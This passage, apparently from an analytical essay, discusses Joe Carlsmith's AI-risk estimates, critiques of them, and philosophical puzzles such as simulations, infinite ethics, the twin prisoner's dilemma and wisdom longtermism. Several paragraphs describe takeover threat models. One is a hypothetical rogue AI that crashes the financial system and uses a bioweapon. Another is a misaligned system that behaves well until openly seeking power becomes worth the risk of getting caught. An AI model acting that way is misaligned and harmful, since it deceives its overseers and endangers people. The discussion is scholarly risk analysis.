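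The superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith about premise 5, where his probability was eight times theirs. Their answers on premise 6 are harder to interpret. They gave a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and their individual answers in 2022 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Some may have expected AI systems to run the world well, and some may have misread the question. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises their product to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

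On a separate question about a longer period, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of artificial general intelligence will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200, assuming such AI exists by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by 2070. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2.4% from that path alone, so their 1% by 2070 does not mean they considered the danger negligible.

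Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. The written arguments in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

The point about their record is the strongest of these. Being unmoved by the reviews is weaker evidence because, as Sempere argues, people who find AI risk implausible rarely spend years building the case against it, so their arguments will tend to look weak next to those of people who work on the question for a living. The argument that he had already allowed for disagreement works only if he had expected about this much of it.

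### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimating the probability of existential risk from AI, at least when governments use the estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. For extinction from AI, there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so estimates rest only on personal judgment.

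Even a forecaster with a good record could exaggerate rare risks enormously without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They add that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public, rather than a guess, before it restricts people's freedom.

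The example is convincing evidence that people can distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million. It is much weaker evidence that they can distinguish 5% from 77%. Scoring forecasts of similar events would quickly reveal a difference that large, but there are too few such events, and Carlsmith's report doesn't solve that problem.

Carlsmith answers that people can do better than complete agnosticism, and that they bet on the future whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that leaves AI development alone is also acting on a view of the risk, and if nobody can know that the risk is 10%, that government can't know that it is negligible. This reasoning justifies using judgment, but it doesn't make Carlsmith's total a sound basis for law. His separate premises are more useful for that purpose, because officials can look for evidence about each one.

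### How people would respond to a serious failure

Most of the difference between Soares's estimate and the superforecasters' comes from premises 4 and 5. Soares gave each 95%, while the superforecasters gave them 25% and 5%. Soares and Carlsmith also argued about these premises, and much of their disagreement was about how well people would learn from failures along the way.

Carlsmith expects developers to try advanced systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and take back control when they find problems, rather than release a system all at once and hope for the best. Any one step could still be fatal, but the probability assigned to that has to reflect what people have learned by then.

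Soares expects people to waste whatever warnings they get. He calls COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bets that it won't lead to a worldwide end to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Only a few academics defend that research, whereas large businesses stand to gain from AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he offered the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, as a counterexample.

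Carlsmith also imagined a much worse case, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people and is stopped only when governments turn off the internet and destroy huge numbers of computers. He thinks this could lead to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb any rival that builds a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to change people's minds, but he doesn't expect one, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

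If Soares is right about that, a survivable disaster probably won't come first, and premise 5 should be close to certain once premise 4 is true. The more slowly AI improves, the longer systems will spend in the range between the two, so this part of the dispute is largely about the speed of takeoff.

Even a slow takeoff wouldn't guarantee that people correct the problem. Carlsmith notes that safety measures may make a system more expensive or less capable, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system with long-term goals might also behave well long after deployment, until seeking power openly was worth the risk of getting caught. This makes evidence on premise 5 easy to misread. Small failures that developers catch and fix suggest that correction works, but if similar failures keep returning in more capable systems, the underlying problem remains. A long period without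 visible failures could mean either that the systems are safe or that their incentives have not yet changed.

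## How the episode says to reason under deep uncertainty

Most of the episode is about arguments that, unlike forecasts about AI, may never be shown to be right or wrong. They start from reasonable assumptions and nobody has found an obvious mistake in them, but nobody knows how to act on their conclusions.

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, sometimes use Ajeya Cotra's image of a "train to crazy town". Someone accepts one surprising conclusion, perhaps that the distant future should be our main moral concern, and the same style of reasoning then leads them to much stranger ones. In the transcript that Wiblin and colleagues published, Carlsmith objects that there is no single track with stops in a fixed order, and he prefers the image of a wilderness. He also says that you can think an idea is worth studying without reorganising your life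 around it, rather than having to choose between doing that and dismissing it.

One example is the simulation argument, which starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could run vast numbers of computer simulations of people like us. Carlsmith argues in his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), that this limits what a person can consistently believe, though it doesn't prove that we live in a simulation. If you give a 50% chance to a world in which simulated people with experiences like yours outnumber unsimulated ones by 1,000 to one, almost all of that 50% has to be credence that you are in a simulation. Carlsmith knows of no decisive flaw in the argument, but he has doubts, partly because counting people this way stops working in an infinite universe.

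Infinity causes problems for ethics too. Suppose every fourth person in an endless line has a wellbeing of 1 and everyone else has 0. Raising some of the others so that every second person has 1 helps infinitely many people and harms nobody, so the new world should be better. But both worlds contain infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so you can match each person in one world with an equally well-off person in the other. If it doesn't matter who gets which life, the two worlds are equally good. One of these two very attractive principles has to be given up, and Carlsmith thinks results like this end the hope of a simple utilitarianism that covers every case.

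### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith is surer of his answer to another puzzle, about whether you can control things that you don't cause. You are a selfish AI system, and a deterministic one, so your program and your inputs fix everything you do. A perfect copy of you is on a spaceship flying in the opposite direction, with exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either take $1,000 (defect) or give the other $1 million (cooperate). Your own winnings are:

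| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, you should choose whichever act causes the best results. Your copy may be light years away, and nothing you do will cause it to act differently, so you should treat its choice as fixed. Whichever choice it makes, you get $1,000 more by defecting. You should therefore defect, and so should your copy, which leaves you with $1,000 each.

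Carlsmith replies that two of the four outcomes can't happen, because your copy will do exactly what you do unless one of the computers malfunctions. If you write a message on your whiteboard, the same message will appear on the copy's. You are choosing between $1 million each and $1,000 each, so you should cooperate. In his view, causal decision theory goes wrong by ignoring the evidence that your own choice gives you about the copy's choice.

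Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. If *p* is the probability that the other agent does the same as you, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. Cooperating is therefore worth more whenever *p* is above 50.05%. This arithmetic isn't in the episode, and the threshold is so low only because the gift is a thousand times larger than the sum you could keep.

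This would be easy to misapply to ordinary life. Carlsmith suggests asking how much your own decision would change your prediction of what someone else will do. Usually it would not change it much. You have better evidence about your friends than your own behaviour provides, and if you cooperate because of an argument in decision theory, you are reasoning differently from a friend who has never heard of it.

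Defenders of causal decision theory can answer that cooperating is only evidence that the copy will cooperate too, and doesn't cause the payout. Carlsmith thinks most academic philosophers still side with them. He points out that these defenders also agree they should try to become people who decide differently before they face such problems. That is awkward for the theory but doesn't refute it, because it can be useful to have a disposition that sometimes makes you act irrationally. In *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, Nate Soares, who has helped develop a rival theory, instead tells Carlsmith that much of the apparent magic comes from framing the problem badly.

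If Carlsmith is right, your choices might also be evidence about what similar beings do in parts of the universe you can never reach. He thinks this deserves serious research but urges great caution about acting on it. He is confident about the twin case but doesn't claim to have a complete decision theory.

### When a theory breaks down

Wiblin felt dismayed after spending a week with these ideas. He might be in a simulation run by beings with unknown aims, or his actions might matter in places he will never see. Any attempt to improve the world could prove harmful for reasons nobody has thought of yet. He wondered whether improving the world was beyond humans, and whether he should concentrate on himself and his friends.

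Carlsmith argues that people can still make choices when their philosophical theories fail. Your hands won't turn into butterflies, even though you may have no good theory of why. If your theory implies that it doesn't matter whether you eat lunch or stab a pencil into your eye, you will still eat lunch, and your reasons for doing so are probably stronger than the theory. He would be just as suspicious of a philosophy that left him indifferent to nuclear war.

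This is convincing when a theory gives no answer at all, as often happens with infinities. People made choices long before they had theories of choice. It is less helpful when a theory gives a definite but strange answer, because some strange answers are right. Carlsmith accepts one in the case of the twins. In the thesis, he notes that effective altruists generally prefer a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives to the certainty of saving one, a preference many people would find offensive. Common sense also rests on philosophical assumptions, which vary between times and places.

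Carlsmith's working rule is to explore strange arguments at length but to be slower to act on them, especially when they conflict with ordinary values or seem clever rather than plausible. Two careful people could apply this rule and reach opposite decisions, and Carlsmith admits that he has no general prescription for getting it right.

Carlsmith's reply addresses some of Wiblin's worry. In an infinite universe, saving ten lives may not change the total amount of good, but ten people still get to live, and Carlsmith says he cared about the people all along. His reply doesn't help with effects nobody can foresee, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) treat cluelessness as a challenge to their own view, including in the form of "conscious unawareness", which means knowing that there are possibilities you haven't thought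 of.

Carlsmith replies that acting locally doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because the full consequences of helping a friend are unknowable too. That is true, but when you help a friend, you usually see some of the results and can change course. Someone trying to influence the distant future gets far less feedback, so the difference in scale matters more than he acknowledges.

### Which questions to take on

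Carlsmith also thinks it's fine to ignore a question you have little hope of handling well, as everyone does with most questions. He recommends ignoring these topics to anyone who finds them distressing or demotivating. He compares this to staying home on election day, when the result still matters but you leave it to other forces.

Comparing ignoring something to not voting can make it sound more harmless than it is. Non-voters add nothing to the count, but people who ignore the side effects of their work still cause them. Carlsmith more exactly describes ignoring something as no longer letting your understanding guide your influence. This matters little if your understanding was too poor to guide anything, as it probably is with infinite universes, but much more if a few hours of reading would have changed what you did.

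Some people find every argument convincing. The blogger Scott Alexander used to read a conspiracy theory and believe it, then read a rebuttal and believe that. He eventually decided to trust the experts, an attitude he called "epistemic learned helplessness". Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable for anyone who knows that a clever, confident person can talk them into anything.

But you still have to choose your experts. A newcomer who defers to academic philosophers will probably reject Carlsmith's view of the twins, but might accept it in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Carlsmith lives. He says such views are more popular there, partly because local researchers have worked on them.

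Carlsmith tries to keep track of which arguments he has studied enough for his own reaction to count as evidence. For a long time, he saw the simulation argument as something interesting that people he respected took seriously, and he assumed he would find problems if he looked. After writing a paper on it, he believes he would have found any obvious hole, though he doesn't think other people should necessarily trust him on that. He wrote the AI report partly so that his reaction to the arguments about AI risk would count as evidence too.

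Carlsmith's report only partly supports this approach, because he later came to think its estimate was too low. His close study seems to have made him more of an authority on how the argument works than on how likely the catastrophe is. Studying an argument closely can also make people attached to it, and they may find it hard to tell that attachment from understanding.

### Leaving hard questions to wiser people

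Carlsmith's main practical suggestion is to help civilisation reach a point where it can deal with these questions better than we can. He calls this wisdom longtermism. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. What he calls welfare longtermism bases this priority on the wellbeing of the finite but enormous number of people who might live in the part of the universe we can affect. The goal of wisdom longtermism is to reach a wise and empowered civilisation, whatever it then decides is important.

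These aims can favour different gambles. Suppose you can have one galaxy for certain or a 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies. The gamble is worth 100 galaxies on average, so a simple utilitarian who wants to fill them with happy people should take it. Carlsmith says it's hard to say, but he suspects that someone who hopes a wise civilisation will work out the ethics of infinity would be more inclined to keep the one galaxy, since success may depend less on the number of galaxies.

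The strange arguments weaken welfare longtermism more than wisdom longtermism. If we are in a simulation, an enormous future is less likely, because simulating it would take so much computing power. If infinite effects are possible, they may outweigh any finite number of future lives. Confusion about both is a reason to want better-informed successors. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith had already guessed that the best response to the problem of infinity was to reach a wise and technologically mature future. After finishing the thesis, he wrote in *A stranger priority* that there was more to say for longtermism than he had explored, and that the wisdom version seemed better able to withstand these worries.

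This gives him a reason to care about existential risk that doesn't depend on a finished moral theory. If everyone dies in a pandemic, nobody will be left to work out the answers, and he says the usual concerns about AI apply in the same way.

When given an argument for acting now on simulations or infinities, Carlsmith asks whether it suggests anything "actively better than having the future people deal with it". That is a higher standard than asking whether it could matter. One such action, discussed in the thesis, is converting as many people as possible to whichever religion promises the largest infinite heaven. Nobody can rigorously show that this is worse than working towards a wiser civilisation, but working towards a wiser civilisation seems to him to depend much less on guesses. Preventing extinction easily meets his standard, because future people can't do it for us. He would also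 have a few people look for other questions that can't wait.

Carlsmith acknowledges in the thesis that the test has a weakness. If we live in a simulation, or if nearly all civilisations at our stage die out, there may be no wiser descendants whatever we do, so the simulation argument is one of the questions that may not be safe to postpone. He also warns that, even setting these possibilities aside, caution about a strange but true conclusion can mean acting far too late.

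### How aiming for wisdom could backfire

Wiblin also asked whether becoming smarter might make things worse, or whether extinction might be better for reasons we can't yet understand. Carlsmith conceded that pursuing a wiser future could be a mistake, and that people might discover this only when it was too late, but replied that every choice is a bet. He argued that people who understand a situation can often handle it better, and that those who care about something often help it. He thought humanity's record of learning and progress also supported pursuing a wiser future, though he called it "not unambiguous". A rigorous case would have to compare the probability and value of different futures, and he didn't claim to have made one.

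Carlsmith's replies give good reason to expect knowledge to help people whose aims are already decent, but weaker reason to expect people to have decent aims. His goal combines wisdom with power, and a civilisation could gain power without wisdom. He warned in the episode against assuming that the future will be wise as long as humanity survives.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) takes up that problem. MacAskill argues that a very good future is fragile, partly because its value may be the product of several factors, so that a serious failure in one would make the whole future much less valuable. For example, a future that scores 80% on each of five factors achieves only 33% of the possible value. He also asks whether most people will aim at what is good. If they won't, preventing extinction is only part of what wisdom longtermism requires, and the rest is harder to specify.

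Other critics worry about what people alive today might have to give up. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* opens with Karl Popper's warning against sacrificing any generation for an ideal of happiness that may never come about. A wise civilisation is a vague ideal, so people could use it to excuse large sacrifices. Carlsmith's caution about overriding ordinary values offers some protection against this. He also observes that many longtermists favour measures that look good on nearer-term grounds, such as preventing engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. But the measures longtermists favour don't settle how much sacrifice their view would justify if long-term and nearer-term considerations conflicted.

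Hyde (2023) argues that longtermists take a short-term view of the long-term future and that a properly long-term view leads to absurdity. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he argues in his thesis that longtermism is not a natural place to stop. But while Hyde treats the absurdity as an objection to the whole approach, Carlsmith treats the confusion beyond longtermism as a reason to be humble and seek wisdom. His response is reasonable only if people today can make wisdom more likely.

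That may be the best point on which to challenge Carlsmith. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone means giving up other principles that are hard to abandon. He thinks critics would do better to dispute its factual claims, including whether we have promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. For wisdom longtermism, the easiest factual claim to defend is that extinction would prevent a wiser civilisation from existing. Carlsmith offers much less evidence that anyone knows how to make a surviving civilisation wise.
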